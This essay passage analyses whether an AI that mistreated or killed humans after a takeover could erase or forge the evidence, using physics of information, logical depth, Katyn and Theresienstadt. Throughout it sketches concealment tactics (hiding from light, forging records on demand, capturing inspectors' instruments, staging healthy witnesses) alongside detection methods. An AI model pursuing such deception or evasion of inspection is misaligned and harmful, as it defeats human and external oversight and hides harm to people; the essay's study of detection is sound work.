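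Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, worked out the number of copies for light that comes from one direction. They define redundancy as the number of separate batches of photons that each supply nearly all the information about which of two positions the object is in. Let δ be the share of information that a batch may lack, t the time spent in the light, and τ the time that the light takes to destroy a superposition of the two positions. When t is much longer than τ:

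redundancy ≈ (t ÷ τ) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (2δ ln 2))

The number of copies grows in proportion to time. Allowing each batch to lack only 1% of the information, instead of 10%, reduces the number by a factor of only about 2.2. A microsecond of sunlight on a grain one micrometre across makes about 100 million copies. Zwolak, Riedel and Zurek (2013), in *Amplification, Redundancy, and the Quantum Chernoff Information*, add that these copies give the grain's position to within about a micrometre.

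A large number of copies doesn't mean that anyone can use them. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, points out that calculations of this kind assume an object much smaller than the wavelength of light. Such an object leaves only a tiny shift in the phase of the light waves, which human eyes practically cannot detect. Objects about as wide as a hair or wider, such as people in a sunlit street, also leave easily visible information in the brightness and colour of the light they reflect.

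Riedel and Zurek found that light arriving equally from every direction leaves no redundant copies. In a 2009 talk, *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, the physicist Charles Bennett uses a pottery kiln as an example. The kiln's uniform glow contains no information about the pots, but a light from outside reveals them.

Air also picks up information about objects, but it keeps it badly. *The Objective past of a quantum universe* (Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak, 2016) explains that air molecules collide with one another and mix up the information they carry until no small sample of air contains it. Photons hardly interact with one another, so their copies survive. *The Rise and Fall of Redundancy in Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism* (2012) concludes that in systems with many interacting parts, highly redundant copies cannot last forever. They disappear as the system settles into equilibrium,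 the state hot tea reaches when it has cooled to room temperature.

### What it would take to undo an event

An AI with extraordinary control over matter might try to reverse an event by sending every particle back to where it started. Zurek (2018), in *Quantum Reversibility is Relative, Or Do Quantum Measurements Reset Initial Conditions?*, argues that in quantum physics, a surviving copy of a measurement's result can prevent the measurement from being reversed. In Newtonian physics, someone who could reverse all the motions in an object and a measuring device could restore both, even if a copy of the result remained in a notebook.

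In this example, a particle starts in an equal superposition of two states, 0 and 1, and a measuring device and a notebook both start at 0. The three digits below stand for the particle, the device and the notebook, and the plus sign joins the two parts of the superposition.

| Step | Combined state |
|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 000 + 100 |
| The device measures the particle | 000 + 110 |
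| The notebook copies the device | 000 + 111 |
| Someone reverses the measurement but leaves the notebook alone | 000 + 101 |

The last step returns the device to 0, but the particle's state is still tied to the notebook's. Anyone who examines the particle alone will find that it behaves as if it already had one outcome or the other, and no longer as a superposition. Restoring the superposition requires reversing the copying as well. Zurek concludes that such a measurement can be reversed only if no copy of the outcome survives anywhere else.

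A photon that has left Earth can be one of those copies, and to catch it the AI would have to travel faster than light. Bennett considered whether an extremely fast craft might overtake the light, since interstellar space slows it very slightly, but he expected the accelerating expansion of the universe to prevent this. Gea-Banacloche argues in *Irreversibility and Quantum Measurement* (2026) that the escape of even one photon can make a measurement irreversible, because nobody can then check whether the superposition still exists.

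Zurek's result is less of an obstacle to a cover-up than it may appear, because it concerns superpositions, and everyday objects practically always have definite positions already. For an object in a definite state, Zurek shows that somebody could in principle reverse the measurement without changing the notebook. The notebook would still contain the truth, so the reversal would not remove the evidence. But to hide a murder, an AI only has to deal with the traces that somebody could read, not reverse the death itself.

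An AI could also stop the light from escaping. In reply to a reader, Aaronson suggested that far-future aliens could keep information recoverable by surrounding Earth with perfect mirrors, and an AI could use a similar barrier for concealment. Bennett notes that reflecting back enough heat to reconstruct a past event would badly overheat the planet. An AI that only wants privacy could use an ordinary roof, if it is in place before the event.

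### How information becomes unreadable

Light from an event indoors soon hits a wall, which absorbs most of it and later gives off the energy as heat. Clouds cover about two-thirds of Earth at any moment, and a thick layer scatters light so many times that no picture of the ground gets through. In both cases the information may survive in principle, spread over the motions of a huge number of particles.

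Bennett estimated that the disorder Earth sheds as heat far exceeds the information its rocks could store. Each square metre of the planet radiates about 10³⁰ bits a year, while rock can capture about 10²² bits per square metre a year in forms that last for geological ages, such as defects in crystals. (His inputs for the rock figure multiply out to 10²³, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

Bennett calls information that leaves in this way "classical but escaped", meaning that it was once definite and public but people on Earth can no longer recover it. One of his examples is a 1965 photograph of raindrop craters in dried mud near Las Vegas. Rain washed the craters away a few days later, and without the photograph there would probably be no trace of them on Earth. Bennett suggests that once the last copy has left, people on Earth have little justification for thinking that one pattern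 of raindrops happened rather than another, though he treats this as a matter of taste. Either way, the escaped information is still travelling through space, where someone else could receive it.

Rock could store much more information about human affairs than it does. Bennett calculates that a film of Earth's entire surface, detailed to the millimetre and the millisecond, would need about 10¹⁶ bits per square metre per year, which is a millionth of his figure for rock's capacity. But he doubts that new rock contains anything like such a film, because natural processes scramble information before rock can store it.

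He also gives a condition for when scrambling makes information unreadable. Suppose that *d* bits of interest go through a thorough scrambling together with *g* bits of unknown junk and some bits whose starting values the investigator knows. The investigator knows exactly how the scrambling works, but can examine only *a* of the bits that come out. Then:

- if *a* is greater than *g + d*, the investigator can recover everything of interest;
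- if *a* is less than *g*, the investigator learns practically nothing.

If a 1,000-bit message is scrambled together with a million bits of junk, an investigator who has 1,002,000 of the scrambled bits can recover the whole message, but one who has 999,000 learns almost nothing about it, however powerful the computer. The remains of a burning city contain vastly more junk than message, and much of the scrambled information has left as heat.

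Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and Mike Steel, a mathematician, argued more generally in 2014 that time destroys information about the past. They drew on the data-processing inequality. Under this theorem, if an event affects today's evidence only through some intermediate state, that evidence cannot contain more information about the event than the intermediate state did. Suppose a clerk copies a yes-or-no entry from one logbook to the next and gets it wrong 10% of the time. If both answers were equally likely, the first copy carries about 0.53 bits of information about the original entry. After ten rounds of copying, the latest logbook is right only 55% of the time and carries about 0.008 bits. No analysis of that logbook can recover the rest. Sober and Steel also showed that some evolutionary processes destroy information faster than others.

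The inequality applies along a single chain of causes. If a visitor photographed the original logbook, the clerk's later mistakes do not affect the photograph. Similarly, later events on Earth can degrade the evidence still there, but not the light that left a city on the day of an event. Cleland can therefore be right that traces are abundant even though Sober and Steel are right that they decay.

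Natural processes erase much of the evidence on a planet's surface even when nobody is trying to hide it. In 2018 Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, and Adam Frank, an astrophysicist, asked whether geologists would notice if an industrial civilization had existed on Earth many millions of years before humans. They called the idea that one had existed the Silurian hypothesis, and they doubted that it was true, but they wanted to know what traces would remain. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, very little of today's land surface is more than a few million years old, and most of the ocean floor sinks back into the planet within about 170 million years.

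Schmidt and Frank concluded that the main evidence of an ancient industrial civilization would be a thin layer of sediment with unusual chemistry, including a shift in carbon isotopes and raised levels of some metals. Much of this would resemble the traces of natural episodes such as the rapid warming of 56 million years ago. Plastics and other synthetic compounds would be more distinctive if they lasted. So would plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years, if the civilization had spread enough of it. These traces would be evidence of industry, but they would not show whether the civilization's members had died of old age.

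Bones would be more informative, but few survive. According to figures that Strasberg cites, fossil hunters have recovered between one *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 16,000 and one in 80 million. At those rates, the eight billion people alive today would leave between 100 and 500,000 specimens for later palaeontologists to find. Even 100 specimens would show that humans had existed, but they might easily be too few to show how most of them had died.

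### The price of deleting a bit

Deliberately erasing evidence does not require advanced technology. Bennett uses the example of Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who disappeared in 1975 and was presumably murdered by the Mafia. The killers could cremate the body, let the smoke and heat escape, dissolve the ashes, and pour the liquid into the ocean. They would also have to tell nobody and eventually be cremated themselves, because their memories are traces too. Bennett thinks the evidence would probably be lost even if the body were burned deep underground, where the heat might take half a million years to escape. Too much of what an investigator would need to interpret that heat has already gone into space.

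An AI could delete its memories without cremating itself. Physics does set a minimum cost for this, known as Landauer's principle. As Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer’s Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell’s Demon*, explains, erasing a bit must raise the entropy, or disorder, of other parts of the device or of its environment. If that disorder takes the form of heat at temperature *T*, the least possible amount is:

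heat per bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, the theoretical minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. In his 2009 talk, Bennett estimated that humanity was recording about 10²¹ bits a year. Erasing a year's worth at that minimum would take about 3 joules, enough to lift an apple three metres. Real machines use far more energy, but an AI in control of Earth's power stations could easily supply it.

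Landauer's principle therefore does almost nothing to prevent a cover-up. It does imply that erasure moves information rather than destroying it. The bit moves from the disk into the disordered motion of nearby molecules, where it is as hard to read as the burned letter. The calculation also covers only the copies that the AI can reach. The AI could not erase information carried by light that left Earth last year, however much energy it used.

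### A murdered city and a dismantled planet

Suppose an AI kills all one million inhabitants of a city within an hour on a clear afternoon, many of them outdoors, and then clears away the bodies. A hundred years later, it takes Earth apart. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity requires about 2.5 × 10³² joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in a week. An AI would be unlikely to use that much energy merely to hide a crime, but it may want the planet's materials.

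| Trace | Where it is after the dismantling | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected from the streets | About 100 light-years away, moving outwards | Somebody in its path with a colossal telescope already pointed at Earth |
| The fall in the city's radio emissions | Also about 100 light-years away | Somebody with a very large receiver who had been monitoring Earth closely |
| Light from deaths indoors | Turned into heat, most of which has gone into space | Nobody |
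| Bodies, buildings and soil | Broken up, melted and mixed into whatever the AI builds | Nobody, though a visitor might have read them before the dismantling |
| Files and memories elsewhere on Earth | Deleted, or in the AI's possession | Whoever the AI allows |
| The AI's own memory of the killing | Inside the AI, if it kept it | Anyone able to inspect the AI |
| Earth's atoms | In the AI's structures | A visitor might recognise Earth's mix of isotopes, but would learn nothing about the city from it |
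| The gap where Earth used to be | The solar system | Anyone who knew that the planet had been there |

Reflected sunlight is the only trace in the table that both shows people dying and lies beyond the AI's reach. Each square metre of sunlit street sends very roughly 10²¹ photons into the sky every second, but they spread out so much that an observer 100 light-years away would need mirrors larger than Earth to make use of them.

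The observer would also need to be watching at the right time. The light from an hour of killing takes an hour to pass any given star. An observer there who is looking elsewhere during that hour will have missed it, though the same light will later reach observers farther out.

A visitor who arrives after the dismantling has also missed the light, unless something sends it back. Bennett calls such a signal an "extraterrestrial fossil" and says that it could happen by arrangement or by accident. A mirror 50 light-years away would return the light 100 years after the killing, but the image would be fainter still. A visitor who arrived before the dismantling would have had a better chance, because it could have searched for graves, chemical residues or a hard disk that the AI had missed. Dismantling Earth therefore removes much of the evidence that a visitor could find, but it doesn't affect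 any light that a distant observer has already recorded.

The AI could have kept most of that light from distant observers in the first place by waiting for an overcast day.

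## Whether a false history can be manufactured

An AI that killed a city's million inhabitants on an overcast day and melted the ruins would still have to explain where the people went. If it wants observers to think that it was kind, it has to fabricate evidence that those people went on living.

### Why forging is harder than erasing

The manager of a care home can easily burn its logbook, but to forge one, the manager has to invent ten years of hot dinners that agree with the grocer's bills, the gas meter, the residents' weights and the memory of anyone who visited. An inspector can check these traces against each other in pairs. Ten traces give 45 pairs, and a thousand give about 500,000. The forged log also has to match traces the manager doesn't know about, such as a visitor's photograph of an empty larder.

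It is easy to make traces agree when they all come from one source. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* gives the example of two newspaper dispensers in the same city, whose contents match because both papers have a common origin. Smashing a piece of glass with a hammer also makes fragments that fit together perfectly. An AI could likewise write one false story and generate every diary, photograph and hospital file from it, and they would all agree. It is much harder to make these records agree with traces that existed before the AI wrote the story and that it can't collect.

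Honest records contain contradictions too, because people misremember dates and clocks run slow. An observer who treated every contradiction as proof of forgery would wrongly condemn some AIs that treated their creators well, and a careful forger would add a few plausible mistakes to make a false record look honest. The contradictions that help detect forgery are those an honest record would rarely contain.

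### Logical depth

Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of how much history an object contains evidence of. It is roughly the computing time needed to produce the object from its shortest description. The object here is a string of bits, such as a digital file or a detailed description of a physical thing.

A million zeros are shallow because a computer can quickly carry out the short description "print a million zeros". A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is more or less the list itself, and printing a list is quick. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can produce them after a long calculation, so they may be deep. Bennett regards a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution.

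The exact definition uses a computer that runs random programs, with a coin toss for each bit. Let P(x) be the chance that the computer outputs x and then stops, and Pₜ(x) the chance that it does so within t steps. The object x is "t deep with b bits of confidence" if:

Pₜ(x) ÷ P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

If b is 20, programs that run in fewer than t steps account for less than a millionth of the total chance of producing x. An observer can then reject the idea that x arose that quickly about as confidently as the idea that a fair coin would land tails 20 times in a row.

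Bennett proved a "slow growth law" for depth. A fast process that follows fixed rules cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof.

### Does a false history cost as much as a real one?

The law seems to be good news for observers. Suppose an AI wants to fake a century of life in a city, in so much detail that the only plausible explanation is that people lived there. If it starts from something shallow, the law implies that it can't take a shortcut. It has to do about as much computing as the quickest plausible way of working out such a century from the beginning, so a perfect fake would cost roughly as much as a full simulation. (Whether the simulated people would really be living those lives is a separate question.)

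The large gap in this inference is that the forger needs to produce only what the observer will check. A century of daily diaries from a million people would come to 36.5 billion entries. If the observer reads 10,000 of them, the rest could be blank. If the AI controls the computers that store the diaries, it wouldn't need to guess which entries the observer will choose, because it could write each one when the observer asks for it.

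The AI also starts with material that is already deep. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) compares a flask of sterile nutrient with the same flask after somebody adds a single bacterium. The sterile flask is very unlikely to produce life quickly. The other soon fills with bacteria, but its depth hardly changes, because copying something deep is easy. An AI that has taken over Earth has billions of real letters, bones and family films to copy and adapt. It would be adding a false ending to an otherwise genuine history.

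Depth cannot distinguish a true history from a false one either. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in Earth's past with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose results look random but follow fixed rules. The living things in that substitute world would be about as deep as real ones. An AI that fully computed a false century would therefore have records as deep as true ones. Even a fake that took little computation might escape this test, since no general method can prove that an object is shallow.

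Depth can also be a poor guide to how hard a history is to fake, because it counts only computing steps. A faster computer gets through the same steps in less time, so faking a century of history need not take a century. Physical work can also make a shallow object hard to fake. Bennett points out that old rocks are shallow even though their isotopes reveal their age, because a computer could quickly work out how an uneventful rock ages. Working out the right isotopes for a fake rock may be easy, but the forger still has to put the atoms in place.

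The slow growth law therefore rules out producing a whole detailed history from nothing with little computation. Few forgers would need to do that.

### What different observers would check

A watcher at a telescope light-years away is the easiest to fool. Even an excellent image of Earth, with each pixel covering 100 kilometres, has only about 16,000 pixels, and an intact planet would supply nearly all of them without any forgery. The AI would have to keep some cities lit and some transmitters running. If it also wanted to send messages in human voices or human prose, it would not need to produce much material. Humanity's most powerful transmitter can send about ten bits a second over 150 light-years, which comes to 39 megabytes a year, or around 80 novels. A watcher 100 light-years away who sends a question cannot expect a reply for 200 years, so the AI would have plenty of time to compose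 one.

The watcher's best defence is its own archive, because false broadcasts have to continue plausibly from the last true ones, and the AI may not know exactly what the watcher picked up. Two watchers in different directions could also compare what they received, in case the AI had sent them different accounts.

A visitor who digs would be much harder to fool. Suppose the AI killed everybody in its first year but claims that a population of eight billion lived happily for another 500 years before choosing to have no more children. At an average lifespan of 80 years, about 100 million people would have died each year, or 50 billion in total. Their bones should show a realistic mix of ages, diets and healed fractures. Their DNA should fit into family trees that lead back to people alive at the takeover. There should also be 500 years' worth of rubbish and wear on stairs. Materials whose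 age can be measured would make all this even harder to fake.

The AI can choose a false story that requires less forged evidence. It could claim that people preferred cremation, or that most of them moved to a single island, which it has carefully prepared. It could forge even less by leaving almost everything true and changing one detail, such as the cause of a disaster. The visitor can respond by choosing for itself where to dig, and by asking why the surviving evidence is limited in ways that suit the AI's story.

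An observer more capable than the forger may also have tests that the forger never thought of. Before anyone arrives, the forger can run every test it knows on its own fakes and correct whatever fails, but it can't do this with tests it hasn't discovered. The observer's advantage is greatest if the forger has finished and left, because the observer can then keep developing new tests and applying them to the same evidence.

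Bennett writes that complexity theorists widely believe some pseudorandom generators are cryptographically strong, meaning no test that runs in a practical amount of time can tell their output from true randomness. Nobody has proved that such generators exist. If they do, an AI could use one to fill in the accidental details of a false history, such as the scratches on a table, and even a much more powerful observer might never notice. But if somebody had already taken a photograph of the same table off the planet, the generator would not help the AI match it.

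### When the AI controls the instruments

All of this assumes that the observer can trust its own equipment. An observer might rely on the AI for translation or laboratory work, or have computers that are open to attack. An AI that controlled the observer's instruments could leave the mass graves as they were and change the readings, without having to forge any bones.

An example from cosmology shows how complete the deception could be. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, imagines a perfectly mirrored box a million light-years wide with the Sun at its centre. Over extremely long periods, random motion inside the box would occasionally produce a copy of today's solar system. The copy's instruments, archives and people would all contain evidence of billions of years that had never happened there. The people could compare all their records and find nothing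 wrong.

Even a small risk of capture limits how confident an observer can be that an AI was kind. Suppose a cruel AI would have a 5% chance of taking over the instruments and making them show kindness. It would then pass the inspection at least 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of kind to cruel therefore can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, no matter how precise the instruments are or how often the observer repeats the measurements. An observer who started at even odds could become at most about 95% confident that the AI was kind.

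Checking the instruments against something familiar, such as a well-known star, might not expose the problem, because a captured telescope could give correct readings for the star and false ones only for Earth. Blind tests would be better. The observer could mix samples from Earth with samples brought from home, whose properties it already knows, and use labels that don't reveal where each sample came from. It could also send some samples home for analysis, if the AI doesn't control the journey.

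### Katyn

In spring 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners on the orders of Stalin and other Soviet leaders. It buried some of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Germany captured the area in July 1941 and announced in April 1943 that it had found the graves. The Soviet government couldn't deny that the bodies existed, so it blamed the Germans by claiming that the prisoners had died in autumn 1941, when Germany held the area.

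*The Katyn Lie* (Wasilewski, 2020) describes how Soviet officials built the false version of the Katyn massacre. After the Red Army retook Smolensk in September 1943, security officers worked at the site for more than three months. They planted papers dated between mid-1940 and mid-1941 beside the bodies, questioned nearly 100 people, and threatened witnesses with charges of collaborating with the Germans. A commission of well-known public figures arrived to investigate only after these preparations. At its first meeting, one member, the novelist Aleksey Tolstoy, said that the graves ought to contain papers from after 1940. The security official who had supervised the preparations agreed that papers from after spring 1940 would be material evidence.

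In its report of 24 January 1944, the Soviet Special Commission (1944) dated the Katyn shootings to between September and December 1941. It listed as evidence nine documents from the bodies. The latest was an unposted card dated 20 June 1941 from a Stanisław Kuczyński who, according to Wasilewski, did not die at Katyn.

The false account fitted the evidence the Soviets knew about. The Germans had published a list of the dead, so the report included testimony from a schoolteacher who said she had hidden an escaped Polish officer after the Germans arrived. She produced a textbook in which she had written a name that was also on the list. The Germans had also reported finding no papers dated after spring 1940. The commission explained this by claiming that the Germans had forced 500 Russian prisoners to remove the later papers and had then shot the prisoners.

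When the commission presented its findings to foreign journalists, it dated the killings to August and September 1941. Richard Lauterbach of *Time* asked why the victims were wearing sweaters and thermal underwear in August. One member replied that the nights turned cold in September, and Tolstoy said the prisoners had had nothing else to wear. Later Soviet documents dropped August and gave the date as autumn, and Wasilewski thinks Lauterbach's question may have been the reason.

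Two Americans from the US embassy, third secretary John Melby and the ambassador's daughter, Kathleen Harriman, went on the same trip. The ambassador sent their memoranda to Washington with *Investigation by Soviet Authorities of the Massacre of Polish Soldiers* (Harriman, 1944). Both noticed that the witnesses had rehearsed their testimony. Melby saw that most of the dated papers on display came from April 1940 or earlier. Kathleen Harriman wrote that nobody in the party could evaluate the medical evidence, so they had to take it at face value. Like an observer with captured instruments, they depended on the commission's own doctors to interpret the bodies. Melby still concluded that "despite loopholes the Russian case is convincing", and Kathleen Harriman also blamed the Germans. She later withdrew that judgement before a committee of Congress.

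Two captured American officers had already seen better evidence in 1943, when the Germans took them to the graves at Katyn. The Moscow Times, in *Secret Memos Show U.S. Hushed Up Katyn Crime*, reports that the officers saw no papers dated later than spring 1940. The good condition of the victims' boots and clothes convinced them most, because men who had spent another year as prisoners would have worn them out.

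German aircraft had also photographed the area on 17 flights between 1941 and 1944. Fischer explains in *Stalin's Killing Field* that Robert Poirier, a CIA analyst, studied these photographs in 1981. They showed that the ground at the graves had changed before the Germans arrived and stayed the same while they were there. They also showed the NKVD bulldozing graves and removing bodies after it retook the site. Although the Soviets could plant a postcard in a grave, they could not alter these photographs because they were in an American archive.

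The Soviet government kept to its story until 13 April 1990, when its news agency named the NKVD as the killers. In 1992 Russia released the execution order, signed by Stalin. According to Fischer, the head of the KGB had recommended in 1959 that the government destroy the files on the killings, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused for reasons that remain unclear.

### The forgeries nobody has found

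People know about the Katyn forgery only because it failed. A successful forgery would still be accepted as history, so Katyn does not show that large forgeries eventually fail.

Suppose historians have exposed 50 forged accounts of atrocities. If they expose 90% of such forgeries, about six remain undiscovered, but if they expose only 1%, 4,950 remain undiscovered. The number of known cases is 50 either way, so we can't use it to work out how often forgers succeed.

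The known cases are also probably unrepresentative, because forgers get caught more often when they are careless or lose control of the places and files that could expose them. The Soviet government lost control of the graves before it began its forgery. Gregory notes in *Lenin's Brain* that the German occupiers exhumed bodies, interviewed eyewitnesses and invited the Polish Red Cross to take part. Decades later, political change opened the Soviet archives. An AI that kept control of Earth might never lose control of such evidence, so it would most resemble the forgers we know least about, those who were never caught.

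An observer could better estimate its skill at detecting fakes by commissioning some. If it hired forgers to make 1,000 false records, mixed them with genuine ones and caught 990 of the fakes, it would know that it could catch about 99% of fakes of that quality. It still wouldn't know how well it would do against a forger better than any it could hire.

### What decides whether a forgery survives

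Three things matter most: how capable the forger is compared with the observer, how many independent traces exist, and how much the observer spends on checking them. A simple model shows how they combine. Let p be the chance that one check exposes the forgery, k the number of independent checks, and c the chance that the AI has captured the instruments or otherwise controls everything the observer will see. Then:

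chance that the forgery survives = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ᵏ

If the observer's instruments are certainly safe, c is zero and the results are as follows.

| Chance that one check exposes the fake | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% survive | 0.003% | practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a forger becomes ten times better at avoiding detection, the observer needs about ten times as many checks. An observer with enough independent traces can therefore catch a much better forger. But once the observer has examined every trace that the AI couldn't coordinate, further checking achieves little, and no amount of it can reduce the forgery's chance of going undetected below c.

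How much effort an observer puts into checking will also depend on whether it wants to know the answer. Colonel John Van Vliet, one of the American officers who had seen the graves, wrote a report in 1945 that blamed the Soviets. The general who received it suppressed it, and later told Congress that the United States had still needed Soviet help to defeat Japan. An alien civilization eager to trade with the AI might be just as reluctant to look closely.

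## Living humans as evidence of good treatment

If the AI spared its creators, it can show an observer the people themselves. Suppose a visitor lands on Earth and meets ten million humans who look healthy and speak fondly of the AI. The visitor might then believe any of four claims:

1. Humans still exist.
2. These humans are well now.
3. The AI has always treated them well.
4. They are representative of everyone who has lived under the AI.

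The visitor can see that humans exist, but not whether the AI once killed them all and later rebuilt the species from stored DNA. Checking that they are well takes longer. Their past treatment is even harder to check, because an AI that tormented everyone for a century and stopped last year could present the same healthy crowd as one that had always treated them well. The crowd may also be unrepresentative, even if every member has had a happy life. If the AI killed all but a few thousand people at the takeover and looked after the survivors' descendants, ten million of those descendants could truthfully say that it had never harmed them.

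### The case for living witnesses

Living humans let a stranger judge the AI without inspecting its mind. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that they may also be hard to fake without using the resources that good treatment requires. A forger can easily write a diary about a well-fed child, but the AI has to feed a real child to show one to a visitor.

This point about resources is strongest for the claim that humans exist. To suggest that it treats them well, the AI only has to look after the people the visitor meets, for as long as the visitor stays. Looking after 10,000 people for a year takes about one eighty-millionth of the resources needed to look after eight billion for a century. If visitors might arrive without warning, the AI would have to keep the 10,000 presentable all the time. But even a ship that comes from 100 light-years away at 99% of light speed arrives about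 a year after the light from its departure, so an AI that was watching could have a year to prepare.

Living humans also become weaker evidence as more AIs accept the argument from later observers. If nearly all kind AIs kept humans alive and only 1% of cruel ones did, finding living humans would favour kindness by almost 100 to 1. If half of the cruel AIs kept some humans alive to show visitors, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1.

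The *Progenitors* post cites a friend who imagined people "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". Nerve stapling is a science-fiction term for pacifying people by altering their nervous systems. An AI that could do this might make miserable people smile convincingly, or make people content with almost nothing. The post's author replied that a kind AI might welcome inspectors, but a cruel keeper can welcome them too if it decides what they see. In 1944 the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran Germany's concentration camps, welcomed inspectors and controlled what they saw.

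### Theresienstadt

In November 1941 the SS set up a ghetto for Jews in Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech), a fortress town in the occupied Czech lands. It used the ghetto partly as a holding camp, and by June 1944 it had sent about 68,000 people on from there, most of them to their deaths.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss humanitarian organisation that inspected prisoner-of-war camps, first asked to visit the Theresienstadt ghetto in September 1942, and the Germans refused. Pressure grew after October 1943, when the SS deported more than 450 Danish Jews there and Danish leaders demanded to know how they were. German diplomats wanted calm in Denmark and ball bearings from Sweden, according to *Theresienstadt*, an encyclopedia entry by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The SS began preparing the ghetto for visitors. According to an ICRC article on the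 visit, the Nazi authorities postponed it five times.

holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes the preparations. Prisoners mended the roads, planted roses in the main square, which Jews had not previously been allowed to enter, and built a bandstand and a playground. Signs pointed the way to a bank that issued worthless money. A building became a school, but nobody ever taught a lesson there. The SS also had some of the living quarters improved, especially those on the ground floors of buildings along the visitors' route.

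The town was still visibly overcrowded, so between 16 and 18 May 1944 the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz, many of them old, sick or disabled. On the day of the visit, the SS banned disabled people and war veterans from the streets. It also moved some Danish prisoners into better housing and told them how to behave. The historian Silvia Goldbaum Tarabini Fracapane writes that it threatened to deport them if they revealed anything about the real conditions.

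Three visitors arrived on 23 June: Maurice Rossel, a young Swiss doctor who had worked for the ICRC only since February, and two Danish officials. SS officers, who had checked the route several times, led them around for eight hours. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, gave them false statistics about deaths and food rations. He had a bruise under one eye because the commandant had beaten him. The visitors came across a football match, a children's opera and the trial of an alleged thief, as if by chance. They could talk to Danish prisoners but to hardly anyone else. By some accounts, Eppstein managed to tell Rossel that there was "no way out" for the prisoners.

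Rossel reported that the SS let the Jews run their own administration as they saw fit. He called Theresienstadt a "final camp", whose inmates were not normally sent elsewhere. The Danes also missed the deception, but they were more restrained and left open whether the ghetto was a transit camp. Rossel gave copies of his photographs to a German Foreign Ministry official, who showed them to journalists to rebut reports of genocide. When an ICRC colleague asked about 30,000 people missing from the organisation's own figures for the ghetto, Rossel couldn't account for them.

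Historians disagree about how much Rossel believed. The ICRC article argues that he realized the visit was staged. It cites expressions of astonishment in his report, sarcastic remarks to his escorts, and a photograph of a concert audience looking at the camera instead of the band. This evidence is thin, and in 1979 Rossel told the filmmaker Claude Lanzmann that he stood by the report and blamed the prisoners for not slipping him a note. Even if he had doubts, he left them out of his conclusions, so they were of little use to his readers.

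In August and September the SS used the improved town as a film set. It chose prisoners who didn't look malnourished and threatened to punish anyone who refused to appear. That autumn it deported over 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz. They included most of the cast and the prisoner who had directed the film, Kurt Gerron, whom the SS murdered at Auschwitz. The SS never released the film to the public but showed it privately in spring 1945, including to another ICRC delegation. The film historian Natascha Drubek has suggested that by then the film may have served to persuade the ICRC that well-known prisoners who appeared in it were still alive.

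### Why the staging worked

Much of what the visitors saw was real. Paul Rabinowitsch, a Danish boy in one of Rossel's photographs, later said that the day of the visit was the only day in Theresienstadt when he could eat his fill. USHMM quotes a survivor who called the summer of 1944 "the best time we had in Terezín". A visitor would have been right to conclude that some prisoners were fairly well that day, but wrong to infer from this how the SS had treated them before, or how it had treated the people who were no longer there. Similarly, Karel Margry, a Dutch historian, thinks critics have exaggerated how much of the film was fake, and that its main dishonesty was in leaving out the hunger, the overcrowding and the transports.

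The SS could mislead the visitors with real people because it controlled the date, the route and the choice of witnesses. Walther Georg Hartmann of the German Red Cross had visited a year earlier, before most of the improvements, and had privately told an ICRC official that the ghetto was dreadfully overcrowded and the prisoners severely undernourished. By June 1944, the prisoners who would have made this obvious had been deported to Auschwitz or were kept indoors. The prisoners the visitors could meet knew that an honest answer could get them deported on the next train.

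The visitors' expectations also helped the SS. USHMM explains that they expected something like the ghettos in occupied Poland, with people starving in the streets and armed police around the edge. The town they visited had a bandstand and looked good by comparison.

The ICRC also depended on German permission for its other work. Its article suggests that it sent a junior delegate partly because refusing the invitation might have lost it access to other camps, and because it could blame his inexperience if the visit went badly. The ICRC didn't publish what he found. An American official in Switzerland explained in a September 1944 message that it feared both German propaganda and upsetting the Nazis (*ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*, Jewish Virtual Library).

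Better evidence was available outside the town. On 14 June, nine days before the visit, a Czechoslovak diplomat gave the ICRC a report in which two Auschwitz escapees described the murder of Jews from Theresienstadt. Two days later the BBC reported that the Germans had gassed 4,000 of them in March. The visitors could not have learned this from anything on their route, but they could have asked where the missing people had gone.

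### What a freer inspector could do

An inspector should choose for itself whom to meet. In the care home where the manager seats three well-fed residents by the fire and locks forty upstairs, an inspector who picks three names at random from a full list has only one chance in 12,341 of picking those three. For a large population, suppose a share *f* of people are mistreated and would say so, and the inspector interviews *n* people at random. Then:

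chance of meeting at least one of them = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of living people would report mistreatment, 300 random interviews have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the population is a million or eight billion. But the AI may supply a list that leaves people out, and the list won't include anyone who has died. The AI could also alter everyone so that nobody complains. If the alteration failed in one person in a million, a population of eight billion would still contain 8,000 people who could report mistreatment. Random interviews would probably miss them, so the inspector should also invite anyone with a complaint to come forward. The AI could still hide these people if it found them before the inspector did.

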